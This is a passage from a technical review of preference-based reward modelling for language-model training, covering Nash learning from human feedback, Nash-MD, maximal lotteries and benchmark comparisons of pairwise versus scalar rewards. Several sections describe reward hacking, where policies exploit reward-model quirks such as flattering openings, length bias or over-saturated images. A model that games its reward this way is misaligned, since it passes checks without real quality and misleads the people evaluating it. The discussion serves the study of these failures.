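With linear models, which predict the rating as a weighted sum of a response's features, training on rating differences is sometimes better than training on raw ratings, and sometimes worse. For example, if accuracy varies widely between prompts but little among the responses to any one prompt, a model can easily learn from raw ratings that accuracy matters. The rating differences within each prompt are tiny and mostly noise, so a model trained on them needs far more data to learn the same thing. Differences work better when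 b(x) is large, and raw ratings work better when b(x) is small and the responses to each prompt are similar. Experiments on toy problems and language-model tasks showed the same trade-off.

These guarantees concern how well a model chooses between responses to the same prompt. Using score differences creates another problem for a developer who needs a cutoff. Subtraction removes the effect of an annotator's strictness, but it also removes any real difference in quality between answers to different prompts.

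## What to optimise when responses have no single score

With a scalar reward model, the obvious target for reinforcement learning is to make high-scoring responses more likely. A pairwise model returns only the probability that people prefer one response to another, so a developer who uses it to train a policy has to decide which comparisons the policy should win.

### Beating a fixed opponent

The simplest target is the win rate against a fixed opponent, such as the reference model or a rival chatbot:

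P(policy over opponent) = average of P(y over z), with y from the policy and z from the opponent

AlpacaEval's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo is a measure of this kind.

Fixing the opponent gives each response a single score, its average win rate against the opponent's responses, which the developer can use as an ordinary reward. But the score depends on the opponent. Suppose again that 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Against an opponent that always writes C, B wins every time and A wins 60% of the time, so training favours B. Against an opponent that always writes B, A wins 60% of the time and B only ties, so training favours A.

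When majority preferences form a cycle, training each new policy to beat the previous one can go on forever. In the Condorcet paradox, two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The best reply to an opponent that always writes A is therefore C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A, which returns the developer to the first opponent.

### A policy that no rival beats

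Munos and colleagues propose to choose the policy that does best against its toughest rival. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of [min over rivals π′ of P(π over π′)]

This describes a game in which two players each choose a policy and one player's gain is the other's loss. Any policy wins half the time against itself, so none can guarantee more than 50%. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that at least one policy guarantees 50%. If both players choose such a policy, neither can gain by switching, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium.

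The Condorcet paradox has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors, and its solution is to write A, B and C equally often. Against that mixture, A ties with itself, beats B two-thirds of the time and beats C one-third of the time, for an average of 50%. B and C also average 50%, so no rival can do better. Any other policy loses to some rival. For example, a policy that writes A more often than B loses to one that always writes C.

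A scalar model trained on the same preferences, by contrast, gives all three responses the same score if annotators compare every pair equally often, because their average win rates are equal. With equal rewards, the best policy under a KL penalty is the reference model. If the reference model writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, so does the trained policy, although a rival that always wrote C would beat it 57% of the time.

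Munos and colleagues also add a KL penalty to the game, for both players. It makes the equilibrium unique, and the equilibrium policy satisfies

probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(P(y over policy) / β) / Z

This is the formula for the best policy in ordinary RLHF, except that it replaces the fixed reward with the response's win rate against the policy itself, which changes as the policy changes. With the reference model above and a β of 0.1, the solution is to write A 47% of the time, B 17% and C 35%, a compromise between the reference model and equal shares.

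Munos and colleagues argue that equilibrium policies reflect the diversity of human preferences better than policies that maximise a scalar score. If the three groups in the Condorcet paradox make up 34%, 33% and 33% of people, a scalar model scores A slightly higher than B or C, and without a KL penalty the policy writes A every time. If the extra 1% is in the second group instead, it writes B every time. The equilibrium policy writes A, B and C 34%, 32% and 34% of the time in the first case, and hardly changes in the second. But a KL penalty would also prevent the scalar policy from switching abruptly, because the scores are almost equal.

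The argument also applies only when preferences form a cycle. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, the equilibrium policy without a KL penalty always produces A, so the 49% never get the response they prefer.

### How Nash-MD finds the equilibrium

The obvious way to train such a policy is self-play, in which the policy's opponent is always its own current version. This can circle around the equilibrium without settling. The traditional remedy is to average all the past policies, but a developer would then have to store many copies of a large language model. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, needs only the current policy and the reference model. Each update has three steps:

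1. Mix the current policy with the reference model to make an opponent. The opponent's probability for y is proportional to policy(y)^(1 − sβ) × reference(y)^(sβ), where s is the step size.
2. Calculate each response's win rate against this opponent.
3. Multiply the opponent's probability for each response by exp(s × win rate), then rescale the results so that they add up to one. This is the new policy.

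Suppose the policy starts as the reference model in the rock-paper-scissors example, with a β of 0.1 and a step size of 10. The opponent is then the reference model too. A, B and C win 50%, 43% and 57% of the time against it, and the first update changes their probabilities from 60%, 20% and 20% to 55%, 9% and 36%. B falls too far because the opponent mostly wrote A. Later updates, with smaller steps, correct this, and the probabilities approach 47%, 17% and 35%.

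Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium without averaging over past policies. After T updates, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)). This bound is weak when β is small. With the β of 0.008 and the 10,000 updates in their experiment, it allows a divergence of up to 12.5. The proof also assumes exact updates to a table of probabilities, which is impossible for a language model.

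The practical version samples one response from the policy and one from the opponent. It then makes the policy's response more or less likely in proportion to

P(policy's response over opponent's response) − ½ − β × log(policy probability / reference probability)

To write the opponent's response, the developer runs both the policy and the reference model and blends their predictions for each token. Blending token by token is not quite the same as mixing the probabilities of whole responses, and Munos and colleagues leave studying the effect of this difference to future work.

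#### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a pairwise model and a scalar reward model of the same size on about 93,000 human comparisons. The pairwise model agreed with people on about 78% of test pairs and the scalar model on about 76%. They then trained a series of policies from the same starting model, and a much larger language model, PaLM 2, judged the summaries:

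| Training method | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the RLHF policy |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the scalar model | 99.0% | – |
| Fixed opponent (the starting model) | 94.3% | 14.8% |
| Self-play | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, 12.5% weight on the starting model | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD, 25% weight | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Nash-MD, 37.5% weight | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Nash-MD, 75% weight | 96.5% | 28.4% |

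The policy trained against a fixed opponent, the starting model, did badly even against that opponent. Poor optimisation explains this better than exploitation of flaws in the pairwise model, which Munos and colleagues suggest as a possible cause. The policy was trained to maximise its score against the starting model, as judged by the pairwise model and with the KL penalty included, yet it had the lowest such score of any trained policy. When an opponent loses almost every comparison, all decent summaries earn nearly the same reward, so the policy has little left to learn from.

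The best Nash-MD policy beat the RLHF policy 59.8% of the time, but this is weak evidence for the equilibrium objective. The two policies learned from different models, one more accurate than the other, and used different KL penalties. The win rate also fell by eight points when the weight on the starting model rose from 12.5% to 25%, then rose by four, so some of the lead may be luck. Munos and colleagues say they ran the experiment to show that the method can work in practice, and that it does not establish that either approach is better.

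### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists had already studied the same solution, which they call a maximal lottery. It picks the winner of an election at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery would beat it on average in majority comparisons. Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that Nash learning without a KL penalty has the same solution. The lottery depends on the margin by which people prefer one option to another, and the win rate is half that margin plus one half. The result still holds if some people are indifferent, as long as they choose at random.

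If one response beats every other by a majority, a maximal lottery always picks it. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group, and it exists even when there is no single winner. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, it might contain many good summaries, with no agreement on which is best. A maximal lottery only picks from this set, so cycles among the good summaries never lead it to pick a bad one.

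The paper demonstrates the difference from ordinary RLHF by training a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name its favourite colour. Of five simulated voters, three prefer blue to red and two prefer red to blue. With these preferences, both methods train the model to say blue. The researchers then add green, which the three blue voters rank last and the two red voters rank between red and blue. No voter's preference between red and blue has changed, but the RLHF policy now says red almost every time, because red has 7 wins across all the voters' pairwise comparisons and blue has 6. The lottery policy still says blue. When the voters' preferences form a cycle, the lottery policy names each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF policy settled on green in the published run.

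These results illustrate the mathematics well but give little evidence of how hard the methods are to use. The lottery policy's training used the exact share of voters who preferred each colour, whereas the RLHF policy's training used a learned reward model. The researchers also filled 10% of each batch with random colours so that the lottery policy kept trying all three. With real text, a developer has neither exact vote shares nor a complete list of responses. Neither policy had a KL penalty, which would have softened the RLHF policy's switch to red.

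### When the methods agree

These methods can disagree even when one response beats all the others. In the colour experiment, blue beats both rivals, but RLHF still chooses red. Without a KL penalty, the methods agree if the response that beats all the others also has the highest average win rate, which is always the case when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, a KL penalty or any other limit on the policy can make the policy with the highest average score differ from the one people prefer. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses that score 0, 0.69 and 2.20. One policy always writes the middle response. Another writes the worst response two-thirds of the time and the best one-third of the time. The second has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69, but people prefer the first policy's response 50.5% of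 the time. This happens because a response's score can raise the average without limit, while its chance of winning a comparison can't exceed 100%.

The disagreement disappears if the game's payoff is the log-odds of winning instead of the probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds are r(y) − r(z), where z is the opponent's response. The policy can't affect r(z), so the best policy maximises r(y) minus the KL penalty, exactly as in RLHF.

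### A chain of revisions

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that the Nash objective is too pessimistic, because it prepares the policy for an adversary. They replace the game with a process of repeated revision. Start with a response x from the reference model, then draw the next response y with

probability of y after x = reference probability of y × exp(U(x, y)) / Z(x)

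U(x, y) increases as more people prefer y to x, and could be the log-odds of that preference. The trained policy should write each response as often as it appears in the long run.

In rock-paper-scissors with two-thirds majorities and a reference model that writes all three responses equally often, the chain moves from A to C with probability 0.57, stays at A with probability 0.29 and moves to B with probability 0.14. In the long run, it spends a third of its time on each response, which matches the Nash policy. Koriyama and Liang prove that the chain always converges, and that it converges faster when preferences are closer to fitting a set of scores. With these majorities, the distance between the chain's distribution and its long-run shares falls by at least 31% at every step, whatever the reference model.

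If U(x, y) is exactly r(y) − r(x), r(x) cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. The next response then doesn't depend on the current one, and a single step gives the RLHF policy. Koriyama and Liang also prove that when the cyclic part of preferences is small, the chain and the Nash policy are almost the same. The first step of either is close to RLHF with each response's reward set to its average U against the reference model's responses. The second step adds most of the correction for cycles, and further steps change little. Xing found only a small cyclic part in Chatbot Arena's votes on whole language models. If the cyclic part is also small in preferences between individual responses, a developer would gain little from finding the exact equilibrium.

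The chain could also revise an answer while a user waits. Koriyama and Liang imagine a user who keeps asking for another answer until their favourite of the three appears. Independent draws from the equal mixture take three attempts on average, while a chain that always moves to the response most people prefer to the current one takes two. A chatbot that avoided repeating a rejected answer would also take two, so the example does not show that knowing people's preferences helps. Koriyama and Liang have not yet tried the method on a language model.

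### Avoiding the worst losses

Two responses can have the same average win rate but very different results against particular opposing responses. Suppose response D wins half the time against every response the opponent might write, while E always beats half of them and always loses to the rest. Both have a win rate of 50%. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) replaces the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. For example, conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst cases. Over the worst quarter of opposing responses, D still wins 50% of the time and E never wins. Horwitz and colleagues prove that a developer using such a measure can still train one policy against itself, which takes much less compute than training two.

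The measure covers variation between the opponent's responses, not between people. A joke that half of people love and half hate may win 50% of the time against every alternative, as D does, so the measure would not penalise it. Horwitz and colleagues allow a separate risk measure for groups of annotators, but their theory is mainly about the opponent.

They tested the approach on safety prompts, counting a win only if a language model preferred the response and a separate model rated it safer. On the worst 12.5% of 100 random prompts, the best risk-averse policy won 37.1% of the time and the comparable ordinary policy won 27.1%. However, this comparison covers only 12 or 13 prompts, and the reported uncertainties are about 10 points each. On the worst quarter of prompts, averaged across four sets of prompts, the same risk-averse policy led by 5.0 points, but the other four risk-averse policies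 led by only 0.2 to 2.0. The results are encouraging, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

### Cost, stability and random answers

All these methods need more computation than a scalar reward. The colour experiment's algorithm rewards each response for its average win rate against the policy's other samples, so it has to compare every pair of samples. Nash-MD needs one comparison per pair, but the developer must also run two models at once to generate the opponent's response. A developer can also use a pairwise model without training on it, as in *CharacterFlywheel*, where the production system used one only to measure win rates.

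Nash-MD's mixed opponent is one way to address unstable training. Horwitz and colleagues recommend another, extragradient, which takes a trial step, works out the best direction from there, and then applies that direction to the original policy. This counteracts circling but requires an extra calculation per update. In their results for ordinary policies, though, extragradient did about as well as a simpler method on the worst random prompts and worse on the other three sets.

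A more basic objection is that users may not want a chatbot to choose its answer by lottery. Chatbots already sample their responses, and random variation between equally good summaries is harmless. Random variation is harder to defend when the answers conflict, for example when a user could be told either to sign a contract or not to sign it.

The lottery also doesn't make people better off on average in the symmetric case. Suppose that everyone in the Condorcet paradox values their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their third at 0. Always writing A and writing all three equally often both give an average of 1. The lottery only prevents any group from getting its last choice every time. If the chatbot could find out which group a user belongs to, perhaps by asking, it could give everyone their first choice and raise the average to 2.

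## Which kind of reward trains better models

Developers can train on joint judgements more simply than with a Nash method, by converting the verdicts into one number per response and giving those numbers to an ordinary algorithm such as GRPO. This lets researchers compare the two kinds of reward by training the same policy twice, once on scores given to each response separately and once on joint verdicts. In most such tests since 2025, training on joint verdicts produced the better policy, usually by a few points. However, few of the tests changed only the way of judging.

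### Turning verdicts into rewards

The most common conversion is the win rate. The judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt, and a response that beats 9 of its 15 rivals earns 0.6. A judge can also rank the whole group at once. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, convert a ranking of K responses with the formula

reward = (responses ranked lower + ½ × responses tied) / (K − 1)

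and then subtract the group's average. If A comes first, B and C tie, and D comes last, the formula gives 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which become 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. A third method compares each response with one reference answer. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, or the predicted probability of a win.

Each method again produces a scalar, but a relative one. If ties count as half, win rates within a group always average 0.5, so a group of excellent answers gets the same average reward as a group of terrible ones. In *ReinDriveGen*, a study of generated driving videos, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out that these rewards are not comparable across groups, so they tracked progress by comparing the trained model's videos with the original model's. Rewards based on a reference answer are comparable across prompts only if the reference answers are equally good.

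Win rates also discard the size of the gaps between scores. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1.9 and 0, GRPO standardises them to 0.76, 0.65 and −1.41, so A and B get nearly the same value. If a judge always picks the higher-scoring response, the win rates are 1, 0.5 and 0, which GRPO standardises to 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025), on image generation, nevertheless recommends using win rates as rewards to avoid exaggerating small gaps between scores. When a reward model gives several images almost identical scores, GRPO's standardisation turns the negligible differences into large rewards, and the image generator then learns the reward model's quirks. With HPSv2 as the reward model, the generator's images became over-saturated.

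But win rates of 1, 0.5 and 0 produce equally large rewards however similar the images are. These win rates can help only if the judge orders close pairs more reliably than separate scores do, as the paper also argues, or if the developer ignores verdicts that are too close. Zhang and colleagues ignore close verdicts by counting a win only when their model gives it a probability above 0.85.

### One judge, several ways of asking

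The cleanest comparison comes from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, who kept the judge, the 1,000 training prompts and the training algorithm the same and changed only how they used the judge. The judge was Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose language model. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter one with GSPO, a related algorithm, and ran each method five times. Arena-Hard tests difficult prompts, and MT-Bench grades answers out of 10 over two turns of conversation:

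| Reward | Arena-Hard, 14B | Arena-Hard, 8B | MT-Bench first turn, 14B | MT-Bench first turn, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.1 | 49.2 | 7.31 | 6.58 |
| Separate scores from 1 to 10 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 7.93 | 7.32 |
| Ranking of the whole group | 49.4 | 50.8 | 7.33 | 7.38 |
| Pairwise win rate | 51.6 | 51.9 | 7.58 | 6.89 |
| Pairwise, with cycles removed | 52.9 | 52.5 | 8.06 | 7.46 |

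Models trained with plain win rates as the reward scored 3.2 and 1.7 points higher on Arena-Hard than models trained with separate scores. Results on that benchmark typically varied by about a point between runs. The win-rate models also did better on a writing benchmark, but the separate-score models did better on three of the four MT-Bench results, counting both turns, so which reward is better depends on the test.

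Scores from a general-purpose judge are also a weak form of scalar reward. *RRC* (2026) reports that when a generative judge reasons before rating a response, it puts almost all its probability on one verdict, so the probability of a good rating barely distinguishes responses of similar quality. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which scoring responses separately compressed each group's scores into about a quarter of the reward range. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model returns a continuous number and doesn't depend on a written verdict. When Liu and colleagues trained the 8B policy with one, Skywork-Reward-V2, the policy scored 50.0 on Arena-Hard, compared with 51.9 for pairwise win rates. But that reward model had a quarter of the judge's parameters, and the training algorithm was different.

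*MatrixReward* (2026) found a larger gap on open-ended writing tasks. Its method judges responses against a list of criteria and combines the results into a reward. The method averaged 63.0 across four benchmarks with pairwise judgements, and 57.9 with separate scores combined in the same way.

Some of the benefit of joint verdicts might come from rewarding responses by rank, which is also possible with scalar scores. *GOPO* (2026) ranks the scores that a Skywork reward model gives to separate responses and trains on the ranks. In a test on instruction following, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained this way reached higher benchmark scores earlier than one trained with GRPO on the raw scores. But ranking didn't close the gap with joint verdicts in *MatrixReward*'s experiments, where GOPO and five other methods that score responses separately all averaged 56.1 or less.

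### Repairing inconsistent verdicts

Pairwise judges sometimes contradict themselves. When Liu and colleagues had AI judges compare every pair among four responses, 5.0% of the sets contained a preference cycle with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers treat these cycles as random errors and remove them before calculating rewards.

Suppose a judge prefers A to B and C, B to C and D, C to D, and D to A. A and B each win two of their three comparisons, and C and D each win one, so win rates leave A tied with B and C tied with D. The ranking A, B, C, D agrees with five of the six verdicts, more than any other ranking. The repair drops the sixth verdict, that D beats A, and rewards each response with its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, which gives A 2, B 1, C −1 and D −2. Finding the best ranking is slow for large groups, so the method uses an approximation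 that takes less than a millisecond for up to eight responses.

The repair raised the 14B policy's Arena-Hard score from 51.6 to 52.9. HodgeRank, an older method that fits one score per response to the verdicts by least squares, reached 52.5, too close to tell the two apart. Both methods reduce the verdicts to a single ranking, so their success supports the accuracy argument for joint judging but not the argument that a reward should preserve cycles.

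More accurate verdicts didn't always produce a better policy. The instructions that made the judge most accurate (85.7%) also produced the most cycles (6.7% of sets), because the judge declared fewer ties. More cautious instructions lowered accuracy to 76.8% and cycles to 2.3%. The policy trained on plain win rates scored 50.6 with the most accurate instructions and 51.6 with the more cautious ones.

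### Comparing with a reference answer

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, describe Pairwise-RL, the largest of these tests. At ByteDance, they trained a reward model on about 262,000 human comparisons to predict whether one response to a prompt is better than another. During reinforcement learning, the model compares each new response with a reference answer in both orders, and the reward is the average probability that the new response is better. A new response identical to the reference therefore gets a reward of exactly 0.5.

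The pairwise reward model predicted human choices better than the scalar one on familiar data (69.5% against 65.8%) and on new kinds of prompt (74.4% against 70.9%), and the two did about equally well on RewardBench. Xu and colleagues then used each kind of reward to train an in-house 70-billion-parameter model with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The model trained with the pairwise reward averaged 52.3 on internal tests, against 50.9 for the one trained with the scalar reward. It also did better on six of eight public benchmarks, including gains of 4.0 points on the reasoning test KOR-Bench and 3.0 on the science test GPQA, but worse on the other two, including a loss of 1.5 points on coding.

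#### Why a reference might reduce reward hacking

Xu and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning mainly to less reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without real quality. The policy can keep raising an ordinary scalar reward. When the reward is the probability of beating a reference answer, it can't exceed 1, so further improvements soon add little. If the log-odds of winning rise from 1 to 2, the reward rises by 0.15, from 0.73 to 0.88, but a rise from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. Training then concentrates on prompts where the policy hasn't yet clearly beaten the reference.

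Comparing an answer with a reference can also cancel the effect of a quirk that both share. If the reward model gives higher scores to flattering openings and the reference has one, the policy gains little by adding one to its own answer. The policy can still gain reward from a trick that the reference lacks, so the comparison limits the reward from tricks but doesn't eliminate it.

The ceiling also works only if the reward model reserves high probabilities for clear wins. The developers of Beam, a language model trained with GRPO on comparisons with a reference answer, found that rewards based on the judge's preference logits were near the maximum even when the responses differed little or not at all in quality. They used plain verdicts instead, but the judge still favoured longer responses, so they subtracted a penalty for length. GRPO weakens the ceiling further because it standardises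 rewards, which enlarges small differences between probabilities near 1.

None of this requires a model that reads both answers. A developer could subtract a scalar model's score for the reference from its score for the response and apply the logistic function:

reward = σ(r(response) − r(reference))

Xu and colleagues describe this version, but their main comparison is between the pairwise reward and standard PPO. The 1.4-point gain could therefore come from reading the two responses together, from the reference, or from both. They also chose a very weak KL penalty because the pairwise reward worked with one, and a scalar reward might have needed a stronger penalty.

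The choice of reference answer also affects the results. Xu and colleagues sampled several answers from the model before reinforcement learning and used a scalar reward model to pick the best as the reference. In tests with a smaller policy, the overall score was 39.2 with a random answer as the reference, 41.7 with the best of 30 and 41.2 with the best of 50. They suggest that the scalar model's top choices become unreliable in larger samples. Using the worst of five answers gave a score of 40.1, which was still better than using a random one, perhaps because the worst answer's quality varied less from prompt to prompt.

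### Gains with several possible causes

The technical report on *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* (2026), a small general-purpose model, describes training with a scalar reward model first and then with a pairwise one:

| Benchmark | Before | After scalar reward | After pairwise reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard V2 | 60.2 | 66.6 | 73.8 |
| Multi-Challenge (multi-turn conversation) | 44.4 | 47.7 | 55.1 |
| LiveCodeBench V6 (coding) | 62.0 | 66.0 | 65.6 |

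The second stage had the advantage of starting from a model that the first stage had already improved. For example, the first stage cut the share of coding answers that ran past the length limit from 5.27% to 0.38%. The pairwise reward model also learned from new data, which paired a strong model's responses with a weak model's, and it read the whole conversation when judging multi-turn prompts. A scalar model could have learned from the same pairs. The table has no run that continued scalar training on the new data, so it can't show which kind of reward is better.

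Coding scores barely changed in the second stage, even though the new pairs included code. LiveCodeBench checks programs by running them, whereas Arena-Hard uses an AI judge, so some of the Arena-Hard gain may reflect the judge's biases, such as favoring longer answers. Similarly, most of the General Preference Model's lead in raw win rates disappeared when win rates were adjusted for length.

#### Driving images

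Zhang and colleagues compared a pairwise reward model with a scalar one on images of vehicles cropped from generated driving videos. The pairwise model picked the better image in 95% of test pairs and the scalar model in 91%. Both used the same frozen image network, but the scalar model was at a disadvantage because its last layer limited every score to between 0 and 1. Two scores could therefore differ by at most 1, which kept the probability from the Bradley-Terry formula at or below about 0.73, while the pairwise model had no such limit.

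The labels didn't come from people either. The researchers made worse images by giving the video generator fewer guide images, so they already knew the order of quality. They then trained the generator with each kind of reward on five unusual scenarios, such as a car rolling over. The pairwise reward produced more realistic vehicles in the published examples, but the comparison has no numerical score. The 95% accuracy can't replace that score, because *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* warns that accuracy on pairs may not predict how useful a reward model is in training.

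#### Ranking correct solutions

Jia and colleagues tested joint ranking on mostly mathematical questions about images. Training that rewards only correct final answers can produce solutions whose reasoning contradicts the answer, so they added a second reward for the quality of the reasoning. The trained model gave a correct answer with consistent reasoning 47.4% of the time without this second reward, 52.3% when a judge scored each solution separately, and 54.7% when the same judge ranked the correct solutions together.

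The published instructions gave the reference answer to the judge that ranked solutions but not to the judge that scored them separately. The ranking judge also saw only correct solutions, while the scoring judge saw all of them and could give a wrong answer with convincing reasoning up to 1 point. Most of the 2.4-point gain came from more correct answers (55.9% against 53.8%). The share of answers that were correct but inconsistent fell only from 1.5% to 1.2%. With 2,500 test questions, each of the main figures has a standard error of about one point, not counting variation between training runs.

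Joint ranking also gave steadier rewards. When Jia and colleagues judged the same responses four times, the average variance of the reward was 0.016 with ranking and 0.026 with separate scores. Some of that difference may arise simply because the ranking method always gives incorrect solutions a second reward of zero. Four formulas for converting ranks into numbers gave similar results, between 53.2% and 54.7%, all above separate scoring.

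### The cost of judging 16 candidates

Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 videos for each scenario and compared every pair. The table shows what different ways of judging 16 text responses would cost if the prompt and each response were 500 tokens long:

| Method | Judgements | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 16 | 16,000 |
| Comparison with one reference answer | 16 | 24,000 |
| The same, in both orders | 32 | 48,000 |
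| Every pair | 120 | 180,000 |
| Every pair, in both orders | 240 | 360,000 |
| The whole group in one pass | 1 | 8,500 |

A judge that writes out its reasoning has to do so for every judgement, which widens the differences further. Beam's developers avoided judging each pair in both orders by always putting the reference in the same position for a given prompt. Any advantage from that position then affects every response in the group, so GRPO subtracts it. Zhang and colleagues reduced the computation by running the large image network once per image and comparing only the resulting embeddings.

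Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *RewardAnything* for judging the whole group of responses in one pass. On their own benchmark, their reward model agreed with the preferred order in 81.9% of pairs when trained on ranked lists, and in 73.2% when trained on the same data split into pairs. But a single pass has to handle a long input, and the computation needed for attention grows faster than the input's length. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with whole-group ranking also did worse on Arena-Hard than those trained with pairwise win rates.

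Developers have chosen different compromises. Liu and colleagues name Kimi K2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 as leading models whose training uses pairwise comparison, whereas *CharacterFlywheel* uses separate scores. *IRPM* (2026) trains a generative judge on pairs but has it score responses one at a time, to avoid the extra computation of pairwise judging during reinforcement learning. *PaTaRM* takes a similar approach and reports an average relative improvement of 13.6% over the original policies on two instruction-following benchmarks, though that figure isn't a comparison with a pairwise reward.

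A fair test would also give both methods the same budget of judgements. Comparing every pair of 16 responses takes 120 judgements. With 112, a judge could instead score each response seven times and average the results, which would make its scores finer and less noisy.
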